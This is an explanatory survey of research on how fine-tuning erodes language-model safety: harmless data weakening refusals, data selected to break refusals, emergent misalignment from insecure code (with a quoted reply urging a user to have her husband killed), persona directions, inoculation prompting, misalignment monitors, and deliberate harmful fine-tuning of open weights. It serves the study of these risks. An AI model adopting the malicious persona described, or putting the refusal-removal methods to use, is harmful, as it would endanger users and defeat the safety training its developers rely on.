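All the weight-rounding methods described so far are post-training quantisation, meaning they work on a finished model. This approach is popular because it takes hours rather than weeks and anyone with the weights can do it. Users download 4-bit builds that other people made, but the developer may have tested only the 16-bit original.

In quantisation-aware training, the software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight but uses a rounded version in every calculation, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value. The software therefore computes the gradient as if there were no rounding and applies it to the high-precision copy. Over many steps, training finds weights that work well after rounding. This method requires a training run,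 and Frantar and Lin both considered it too expensive for large models in 2022 and 2023.

Developers have since used quantisation-aware training on some large open-weight models, generally in a short final phase. Google released 4-bit versions of Gemma 3 in April 2025 after extra training with rounding. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4, a format it had applied during post-training, the stage that includes safety training. The larger model has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80 GB GPU. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was also trained this way and stores most of its weights as 4-bit whole numbers.

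With such a release, the developer can run safety tests on the same 4-bit weights that users download. This advantage lasts only until someone changes the weights. People commonly fine-tune one of these models by converting it to 16 bits, training it and rounding it again. If they round it with an ordinary post-training quantisation method, they bring back rounding errors that the original training had taught the model to tolerate.

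## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data, such as school maths, science questions or general instructions, often weakens its refusals, even though many people who do this don't intend to change what the model refuses. The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings, and some reported losses come from how researchers judged the replies.

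### The first results, from 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on three ordinary datasets for one epoch (one pass through the data). Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. The researchers tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat at the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128 examples per update. GPT-4 then scored the replies to the HEx-PHI requests from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate counted only scores of 5.

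| Harmfulness rate, before → after | Alpaca | Dolly | LLaVA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% → 31.8% | 4.5% → 23.9% | not applicable |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% → 16.1% | 0.6% → 12.1% | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's request. Refusals weakened more for some kinds of request than for others, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest categories in both models, perhaps because the original safety training covered them less well.

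Newer open models are vulnerable too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two such models on 100 random Alpaca examples for five epochs. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Why harmless examples might do this

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training it to be more helpful may work against training it to be harmless. *DataShield* (2026), a method for filtering training data, assumes a version of the second idea, that harmless tuning makes the model more compliant in general. That idea would fit what researchers know about the first few tokens of a reply. Researchers usually remove refusals from Alpaca and Dolly before these experiments,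 so every example shows a request followed directly by an answer, and nothing in the data keeps the model's apologetic openings likely.

But a tendency to answer everything can't be the whole explanation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, but replaced the original answers with ones the model had written itself. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it fell. The mechanics of fine-tuning were the same in both cases, so the damage must come mostly from something new in the content or format of the answers. A model already gives its own answers a high probability, so training on them probably changes the weights very little.

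A more mathematical explanation looks at the direction of each update. Suppose the software takes one small training step on an example z. The loss on another example z′ then falls by approximately

η g(z) · g(z′),

where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss on each example. If z is a harmless question and z′ is a harmful question with a harmful answer, a large positive product means that learning z also makes the harmful answer more likely.

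He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used this product to search for harmless examples that weaken refusals unusually strongly. They computed the average gradient for ten harmful questions with harmful answers, and again for the same questions with refusals. An example scored highly if its gradient resembled the harmful-answer average more than the refusal average. They used only the first ten tokens of each answer, because these carry most of the information about whether a model is refusing. A simpler method compared the model's activations on each example with its activations on harmful ones.

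Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to none of the 520 test requests. The rate rose to 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples and to 71.0% after training on the 100 examples with the most suspicious activations. Training on 100 openly harmful examples produced a slightly lower rate, 65.8%. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or maths problems, which a person screening the data would be unlikely to remove.

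*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also reports that the updates that improve a task and those that preserve safety tend to point in conflicting directions. Guo and colleagues doubt that this conflict is the main cause of the loss of safety. They ranked Alpaca examples with He's gradient method and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 that conflicted least with safety. The rate of unsafe replies still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

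Guo and colleagues propose instead that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact but disrupts the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal. They measured how sharply the model's probabilities for a refusal responded to small changes in the weights. After tuning on 100 examples, this sensitivity was 11.2 times as high as before in one MLP matrix of the last layer, compared with only 1.2 times for correct answers to science questions. They also decoded the activations at each layer into tokens. The signal for refusing still rose through the network, but the signal for complying now rose earlier and ended higher.

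Their other evidence is less convincing. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the model computes its next token directly from that output, so almost any difference between two models would transfer this way. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" also cut the unsafe rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one safety-trained version of Llama. But Llama-2's base model, which has had no safety training, also mostly refuses once its reply begins with an apology, so the drop doesn't show that the safety training survived.

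### Drift towards a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout training instead of comparing only the start and the end. To tell which changes were dangerous, they trained two reference models from copies of the chat model, one on 3,000 unsafe examples and the other, using DPO, on 10,000 comparisons that favoured safe replies. Subtracting the original weights θ₀ from the weights of each gave a danger direction and a safety direction. Moving the original weights along the danger direction made the model steadily less safe, while the safety direction made it safer.

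They then trained the original model on harmless data with LoRA and measured, at each step t, how far the weights θₜ had moved along each direction V:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖.

Training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved its weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. A reward model's safety score for the replies fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights moved the first 6 units along the danger direction. After that the drift slowed, but the score fell below 1. The model seems to keep refusing through a certain amount of change and then lose its refusals quickly, so a check early in training could look reassuring.

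Wang and colleagues found the same drift in all six combinations of three models and two datasets, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca. Increasing the number of Alpaca examples from 3,000 to 50,000 raised the final distance along the danger direction from about 8 to 12 and lowered the safety score from 3.8 to −0.3.

The "danger direction" may not be specific to danger. Wang and colleagues produced it by supervised training on answers to requests, which is also how harmless tuning works. The two could move the weights in similar ways just because both teach the model to answer. The safety direction came from a different training method, which could be one reason the weights barely moved along it. Another reference model, trained on a separate set of harmless answers, would help distinguish drift towards danger from drift towards answering in general.

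The second half of the study is a stronger test because the researchers used the directions to make predictions. For every training example, they computed the update that one training step on it would make to each adapted matrix. They scaled each update to length one, because otherwise examples with short answers scored too high. They then measured how far the update pointed along the danger direction, subtracted how far it pointed along the safety direction, and summed the results over all the matrices. They ranked the examples by this score, drew five groups of 1,000 from the highest-risk part of the ranking to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply after training on each Dolly group, with the danger direction taken from the BeaverTails dataset.

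| Model | Highest risk | Second | Middle | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The unsafe rate fell at every step down the ranking in 10 of 12 tests, which covered two datasets and two versions of the danger direction. Earlier scoring methods, including He's, rarely put the groups in the right order. The scores also worked for other models. Those computed on Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the groups for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the unsafe rate fell from 28.9% for the highest-ranked group to 2.0% for the lowest.

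Wang and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, scoring the training examples directly with a safety reward model. The average gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 44 percentage points, nearly as large as the 50 for their own method. Some of the riskiest examples in these "harmless" datasets may therefore contain answers that a safety filter could catch.

These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Guo and colleagues, whose least conflicting examples still did great damage. But Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned their models at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, while Wang's used the same rate with rank-8 LoRA, which generally tolerates a much higher rate. Choosing examples carefully may help only when the training is gentle enough.

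### How much is due to poor training settings?

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, treat the loss of safety as a trade-off with capability and derive limits on it that depend, among other things, on how similar the training data is to the safety data. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, dispute that this loss is inevitable and argue that poor training settings often cause it. Using Llama models and three ordinary datasets (Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA), they cut the share of unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, while keeping performance on the task.

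Kim and colleagues also propose averaging the weights during training. An exponential moving average keeps a running copy of the weights, θ̄, and after each update moves it slightly towards the newly trained weights θₜ:

θ̄ₜ = β θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) θₜ.

The copy starts as the original model, and β is a number just below 1. With β = 0.99, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 updates. Averaging smooths out sudden changes in the weights and keeps the result closer to the safety-trained model. Kim and colleagues report that their version preserved safety without using safety examples, and did better than existing methods that add them to the training data.

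Other experiments support the view that training settings matter. When Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and used smaller batches, harmfulness generally increased. Guo and colleagues used the same high rate with batches of only 20, and the 100 examples that broke Llama-3.1's refusals also lowered its score on the MMLU exam from 68.6% to 55.0%. Few developers would want to use a model that had lost so much general ability. In Qwen2.5, though, general damage can't fully explain the rise in the unsafe rate to 63.6%, because the same training lowered the MMLU score only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

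Calling the settings "poor" also makes the problem sound easier to avoid than it is. Qi's 16.1% on Alpaca came from the officially recommended settings. Fraser and colleagues used LoRA with a low learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, and batches of 64, and harmfulness still rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset they tried. A developer who looks only at task accuracy may have no reason to suspect such settings.

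Kim and colleagues' counting method is also a problem, because their 16% and 5% come from keyword matching, which treats any reply without a refusal phrase as unsafe. On a model that He and colleagues had trained on harmful examples, keyword matching gave an unsafe rate of 95.3%, compared with 65.8% from a GPT-3.5 judge. The improvement that Kim and colleagues found is probably real, since the settings made a large difference, but how much it reduced harmful content is uncertain.

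### One-word answers and other problems of judgement

Developers normally keep the settings and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) that do best on the task, but safety studies often choose theirs more arbitrarily. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at the National Research Council Canada therefore measured task accuracy and safety together in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026).

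They tuned two Llama chat models (1 and 8 billion weights) and two Qwen-3 models (4 and 8 billion) on each of five datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K (maths problems with written solutions), Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). They used LoRA at ranks 16 and 64, on either two attention matrices per layer or all the matrices, and trained for five epochs. They then tested the models on 1,840 harmful prompts from four collections and used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, to identify harmful replies.

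Harmfulness generally rose in the first epoch or two and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe on average as before tuning, and Qwen-3-4B, which started with a high harmfulness rate of 27%, had improved. Only the small Llama became more harmful on average. Task accuracy was usually highest at the last epoch, so a developer choosing by accuracy would often pick a model whose safety had already recovered. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers. Qi and colleagues had seen that more epochs do not always increase harmfulness, and suggested that an overfitted model also becomes worse at writing harmful answers.

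The exceptions were the Qwen models trained on ARC and BoolQ, whose harmfulness rates swung widely. The researchers read the replies and found that many were meaningless. The models had learned to answer everything, including the safety prompts, with a letter or a single word. For example, when a user claimed to have murdered a friend and asked how to destroy the evidence, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE". This neither refused the request nor helped with it, and Llama Guard labelled it unsafe.

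The table shows harmfulness rates, as measured by Llama Guard, for the checkpoints with the best task accuracy. It also includes Safe LoRA, which adjusts a finished adapter to bring its changes more in line with those made by the original safety training.

| Harmful replies | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
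| GSM8K, LoRA | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| GSM8K, Safe LoRA | 7.2% | 3.2% | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| Science10k, LoRA | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Science10k, Safe LoRA | 8.3% | 6.7% | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| ARC, LoRA | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| ARC, Safe LoRA | 4.8% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 18.6% |
| BoolQ, LoRA | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |
| BoolQ, Safe LoRA | 17.1% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 8.2% |

With ordinary LoRA, the two datasets that teach written answers changed the harmfulness rate by less than 2 percentage points in every model except Qwen-3-4B, where the rate fell sharply. The largest increases by far were for the Qwen models on ARC, where the judge was least reliable.

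Safe LoRA lowered harmfulness in 11 of the 16 comparisons, one by a negligible 0.02 points, and raised it in the other five. It also lowered task accuracy in 11 of the 16, sometimes by a large amount, as when Llama-3.2-1B fell from 55.4% to 47.4% on Science10k. On GSM8K, however, both Qwen models became more accurate as well as safer. On ARC and BoolQ, Safe LoRA also kept replies more coherent, so part of its apparent safety benefit there may come from the judge having coherent replies to score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report better results for the Safe LoRA checkpoints with the lowest harmfulness, but comparing these with LoRA checkpoints chosen for accuracy favours Safe LoRA.

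Even when replies were fluent, the measured effect of fine-tuning could depend on the prompts and the judge. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on GSM8K, its final harmfulness rate was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench prompts but above it on prompts the researchers had drawn from the BeaverTails dataset. They also compared Llama Guard's harmfulness ratings with those of a judge that checks only whether the model complied. On models tuned on Alpaca, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because a model can answer a harmful prompt with safe information. For Llama-3.2-1B, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

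Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of a model's replies as well as their safety, because high perplexity can be a sign of incoherence. For a model that answers only with option letters, they suggest rewriting harmful prompts as multiple-choice questions. This would test the model the way people will use it, and they cite other work in which multiple-choice wording led models to answer prompts they would otherwise refuse.

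### Which losses hold up

The evidence that refusals really weaken is strongest where models still write fluent text and several runs give the same result. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, five times each with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Harmfulness rose every time. On requests for hate speech, the Mistral model trained on Dolly also wrote more toxic replies than before, so the change involved more than missing apologies. The Llama model also complied more often, but its replies were barely more toxic. When asked for insults to use on a relative, one version wrote a bland sentence about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance.

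Small differences between models are much less certain. In the most extreme case, two Llama models that differed only in their random seed complied with 73% and 82% of harmful requests. Retesting the same model could also change the result, because the software samples tokens at random. Most of the differences of 1 or 2 points in the table above could easily be due to chance.

Studies also disagree about how longer training affects harmfulness. With more epochs, Fraser's models stayed at their raised level of harmfulness or got worse, while most models in the later study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues recovered. The later study used a learning rate ten times as high, as well as different models and data, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the different results.

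The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo are probably out of date for models tuned through a company's own service. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues tuned GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI, and it became less harmful than the original. The training log listed a safety evaluation, and the researchers concluded that OpenAI had added safeguards. People who download an open-weight model and tune it themselves don't get such safeguards unless they add them.

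## Is low-rank tuning safer than full fine-tuning?

LoRA could be safer than full fine-tuning because an adapter changes each matrix in only a few directions and usually causes less forgetting. It could also be less safe, because an adapter with little capacity may be unable to learn a difficult task without affecting other behavior. If the model already has a broad tendency that fits the training data, strengthening it may be the easiest way to lower the loss, and that would also change replies to unrelated requests.

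LoRA does not guarantee safety, since it can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. *SaLoRA* (2025), which proposes a safer kind of adapter, reports the same effect for variants such as DoRA and PiSSA. The most detailed comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning concerns a different problem, in which a model gives malicious answers to ordinary questions.

### Emergent misalignment

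Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of questions unrelated to code, compared with none for the original model. When a user complained about her husband, for example, the fine-tuned model suggested having him killed.

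The rate varies widely between models. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) cites rates of about 50% for GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Betley's team tuned with a rank-32 adapter.

Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take part in dangerous sports. They produced emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using low-rank adapters for the larger ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an earlier setup that used a rank-1 adapter, so an adapter with very little capacity can be enough to produce the effect.

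Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained rank-16 adapters on 1,000 of the sports examples. Between 7.4% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 26.4% (Mistral-7B) of the scored replies were misaligned. Training on safe answers to the same prompts gave a rate of at most 0.5%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also found almost no effect from similar controls across twelve datasets and eight open-weight models. The misalignment therefore comes from the harmful answers, not from fine-tuning on the same subject.

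Emergent misalignment is distinct from losing refusals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. It gave bad replies in a few narrow areas, but its replies became broadly malicious only after they fine-tuned it on incorrect advice.

They also searched GPT-4o for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features. Several features that became stronger after harmful training resembled characters, and the researchers called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the tuned models' activations suppressed misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found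 features with similar effects in four open-weight models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. Pretraining probably teaches a model to write as a malicious character, and fine-tuning on harmful answers then makes it more likely to do so.

### The same insecure code, with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt took the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B and trained each on Betley's insecure code, using either a rank-32 adapter on all the matrices or full fine-tuning. Both methods trained for one epoch on the same examples in the same prompt format. They then asked the models Betley's eight questions many times and had another Qwen model judge the replies. This judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 test replies. The table shows the share of all replies that were both coherent and misaligned.

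| Training on insecure code | Instruct model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The difference held up across four training seeds. With LoRA, the instruct model's rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than after training on secure code, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 6.3. With full fine-tuning, the two rates differed by 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

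Drake and Eberstadt then varied the rank of the adapter, with one run for each rank.

| Rank | Misaligned, of all replies | Misaligned, of coherent prose replies | Rate of insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Models tuned on code often answer ordinary questions with code, which lowers the measured misalignment rate without making the models better aligned. But misalignment also fell among prose replies, so code replies can't be the whole explanation.

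The activations showed a similar pattern. Drake and Eberstadt computed a "persona direction" from misaligned and aligned replies, using the same subtraction that gives the refusal direction. The cosine between this direction and the shift in activations caused by training was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was −0.10, meaning the activations had moved slightly away from the persona. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved them away almost as far, so this reversal is an effect of the training method rather than of the harmful data.

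### Distance and capacity

By contrast, the instruct model gave misaligned replies 22.1% of the time after full fine-tuning on openly harmful data (Turner's bad medical advice), compared with 1.0% after training on good medical advice. A 7-billion-weight model gave misaligned replies about 24% of the time after full fine-tuning on the bad advice.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to both how far the task is from the model's existing harmful behaviour and how much capacity the training method has. Insecure code looks like ordinary programming, so they consider it distant. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to teach it as a separate skill, but training a low-rank adapter may more easily strengthen the harmful persona, which also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Bad medical advice is much closer to general malice, so learning it should produce broad misalignment with either method.

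The researchers tested several simpler explanations. Openly harmful data did not always cause more misalignment. The sports advice, which raters scored as the most harmful, gave a misalignment rate of 6.4%, compared with 13.9% for financial advice and 21.7% for medical advice. LoRA's small weight changes were not the cause either, because misalignment stayed at about 1% or less when the researchers penalised large changes during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Full fine-tuning also did not strengthen the persona first and suppress it later, since the rate never exceeded 0.75% at any checkpoint, including one after only 11 updates.

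The training loss provides more direct evidence. Before training, pushing the activations towards the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning the slope was −0.004, so the persona no longer helped. This fits the idea that the persona is a shortcut that a model with enough capacity doesn't need. But the slope on secure code, which causes no misalignment, was already −0.37 before training. Much of the effect is therefore unrelated to whether the code is insecure.

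The size of the slope after full fine-tuning also put the four harmful datasets in the right order, from code (0.004) through sports (0.106) and finance (0.130) to medicine (0.150). A random ordering of four datasets would be right once in 24 times. Measuring the slope requires a model already trained on the data, so this method cannot yet screen a dataset before training.

Distance is the weakest part of the account because Drake and Eberstadt's geometric measure of it barely separates code from medical advice. There is therefore a risk of calling a dataset "close" simply because it caused misalignment. GPT-4o is a difficult case because it became misaligned after what Wang and colleagues at OpenAI describe as full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code is closer to harmful behaviour in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they cannot check this.

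### Transplanting and removing the persona

To test whether the persona direction causes misalignment, Drake and Eberstadt took it from one model and added it to the activations of a second model that shared only its pretraining. Across three seeds, an average of 2.8% of the second model's replies were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction of the same size. They left out a fourth seed because its source model had produced only one misaligned reply, too few to compute a direction. The effect was small but appeared on all eight questions.

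The reverse test used the model tuned on bad medical advice, which had more misalignment to remove. Erasing that model's own persona direction in one group of layers cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect, and erasing the persona direction taken from the insecure-code models didn't help either. The directions for code and medical advice overlap only partly, so "the persona" is probably a group of related directions.

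Removing the direction during training can even increase misalignment. When the researchers fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, they pushed its activations away from the persona throughout training. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50% on average over three seeds, while random pushes did not raise it. They attribute this to training compensating for the push by strengthening the persona further. On insecure code, by contrast, erasing the direction during LoRA training reduced misalignment among prose replies to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they erased a random direction.

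### Inoculation prompting

A simpler way to prevent emergent misalignment is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) train a model with a system prompt that requests the unwanted trait, then test it without that prompt. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the prompt, the model replied in English but still often used capitals.

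The method also worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to insecure code and two other datasets greatly reduced broad misalignment, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Tan and colleagues think the prompt makes the harmful answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them did not.

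Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a security exercise that the user had asked for. With rank-32 LoRA, this inoculation cut misalignment from 4.75% to zero in the instruct model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. It also removed part of the narrow behaviour in the instruct model, where the share of coherent code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%. These results come from one run per condition.

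Inoculation does not always remove the behaviour completely. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still brought out broad misalignment in their inoculated models. One such prompt was "You write insecure code", which contains no instruction to be malicious. A test with only the default prompt would miss this misalignment.

### How far the LoRA result extends

The main comparison used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. This difference is unlikely to explain why full fine-tuning looked safe. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵, for up to three epochs, and misaligned replies never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose replies. They did these extra runs only for full fine-tuning, so LoRA's misalignment rate could still depend on its settings. That rate fell from 4.8% to 2.1% when they used the model's normal chat format.

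Model size made a larger difference. In Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion weights, LoRA training on insecure code produced misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code, but its misalignment rate rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, which could be due to chance. So far, only Qwen2.5-32B has shown both high misalignment at low ranks and almost none after full fine-tuning.

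Nghiem and colleagues found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned four smaller models at different adapter ranks on three datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, with one run per combination. The table shows the average misalignment rates.

| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 27% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 37% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 10% | 23% |
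| Gemma-2-9B | 6% | 19% | 25% |

They also fully fine-tuned the models on risky financial advice and on subtly wrong professional advice, and the rate was between 17% and 37% in every run. When trained on the professional advice, Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 28–34% with full fine-tuning but 12–18% with a rank-16 adapter.

A likely reason is that the smallest adapters learned less of everything. Nghiem and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples for two epochs and adapted two attention matrices per layer. Full fine-tuning shifted the models' activations almost as far as they would go within 10 updates, while LoRA took about 60. If the harmful behavior is easy to learn, a model trained with a weaker method may learn less of it. This result and Drake and Eberstadt's could then both be right, because they involve different data and model sizes. But the averages in the table combine insecure code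 with openly harmful data, so they don't test this explanation directly.

The training method also affects how well developers can detect misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that predicts it from changes in activations during training. The monitor missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints in new LoRA runs but about 22% after full fine-tuning, so a monitor calibrated on one method may need adjusting for the other.

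### LoRA as a safety patch

LoRA can also be used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using each method on the safety data alone and with 12,000 general examples mixed in. Each cell in the table below gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, followed by the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

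| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1%, 7.65 | 18.3%, 7.43 | 56.7%, 6.55 |
| Full, safety data only | 0.1%, 6.64 | 0.1%, 6.06 | 0%, 3.08 |
| Full, mixed data | 16.3%, 6.80 | 15.3%, 7.10 | 29.4%, 5.83 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8%, 7.64 | 0.5%, 7.31 | 7.2%, 6.20 |

Full fine-tuning on safety data alone stopped nearly all the attacks but seriously damaged the models. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, well below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model was probably refusing or failing to answer in the expected form. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA stopped fewer attacks but kept Llama's MMLU score at 53.5%.

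With DPO, LoRA's advantage was much less clear. On Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning on safety data alone cut the attack success rate to 16.0%, while LoRA cut it only to 29.4%. Both kept MT-Bench scores close to the original, but full fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a maths test from 71.2 to 66.4. Full fine-tuning with DPO again destroyed most of Mistral's general ability. LoRA also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning, although Thinking Machines Lab found that this tenfold ratio works best.

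Mou and colleagues attribute the preserved ability to the direction of the changes, which they found were largely at right angles to the main directions of the original weights. This seems to conflict with the work on intruder dimensions, in which new directions seemed to cause forgetting. Whatever the explanation, the practical result may extend to other models. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) argues that LoRA also lets developers add refusals to reasoning models without the usual loss of reasoning ability.

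A separate safety adapter is easy to update as new attacks appear. When Mou and colleagues added jailbreak types in three rounds, the attack success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%, with little loss of general ability. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the adapter out, so it protects users only if the provider loads it or merges it into the weights.

### When the choice of method matters

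So far, the evidence that LoRA is more dangerous than full fine-tuning comes only from training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, with adapters of rank 32 or below. Training on openly harmful advice makes models broadly misaligned with both methods, and full fine-tuning appears to be at least as bad as LoRA in models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA model on the medical advice, so their work does not settle that comparison at 32 billion weights. LoRA has a clearer advantage in supervised refusal training of models with 7 or 8 billion weights, where it preserves more general ability. None of this shows that either method is better at preserving refusals when models are trained on ordinary harmless data, and the training settings are a better-documented risk there than the choice of method.

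## Does safety training survive deliberate attempts to remove it?

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. Someone who wants to remove them deliberately can train the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which researchers call harmful fine-tuning. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can do this. So can customers of a fine-tuning service, where a company keeps the weights private but trains them on data that customers upload.

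Efficient tuning methods let people with much less hardware try to remove a model's safety training. Fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights takes about 1.1 TB of memory at 16 bytes per weight, which requires at least 14 H100s. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes 35 GB, so one large GPU can hold it and train an adapter on top.

### Early attacks and their cost

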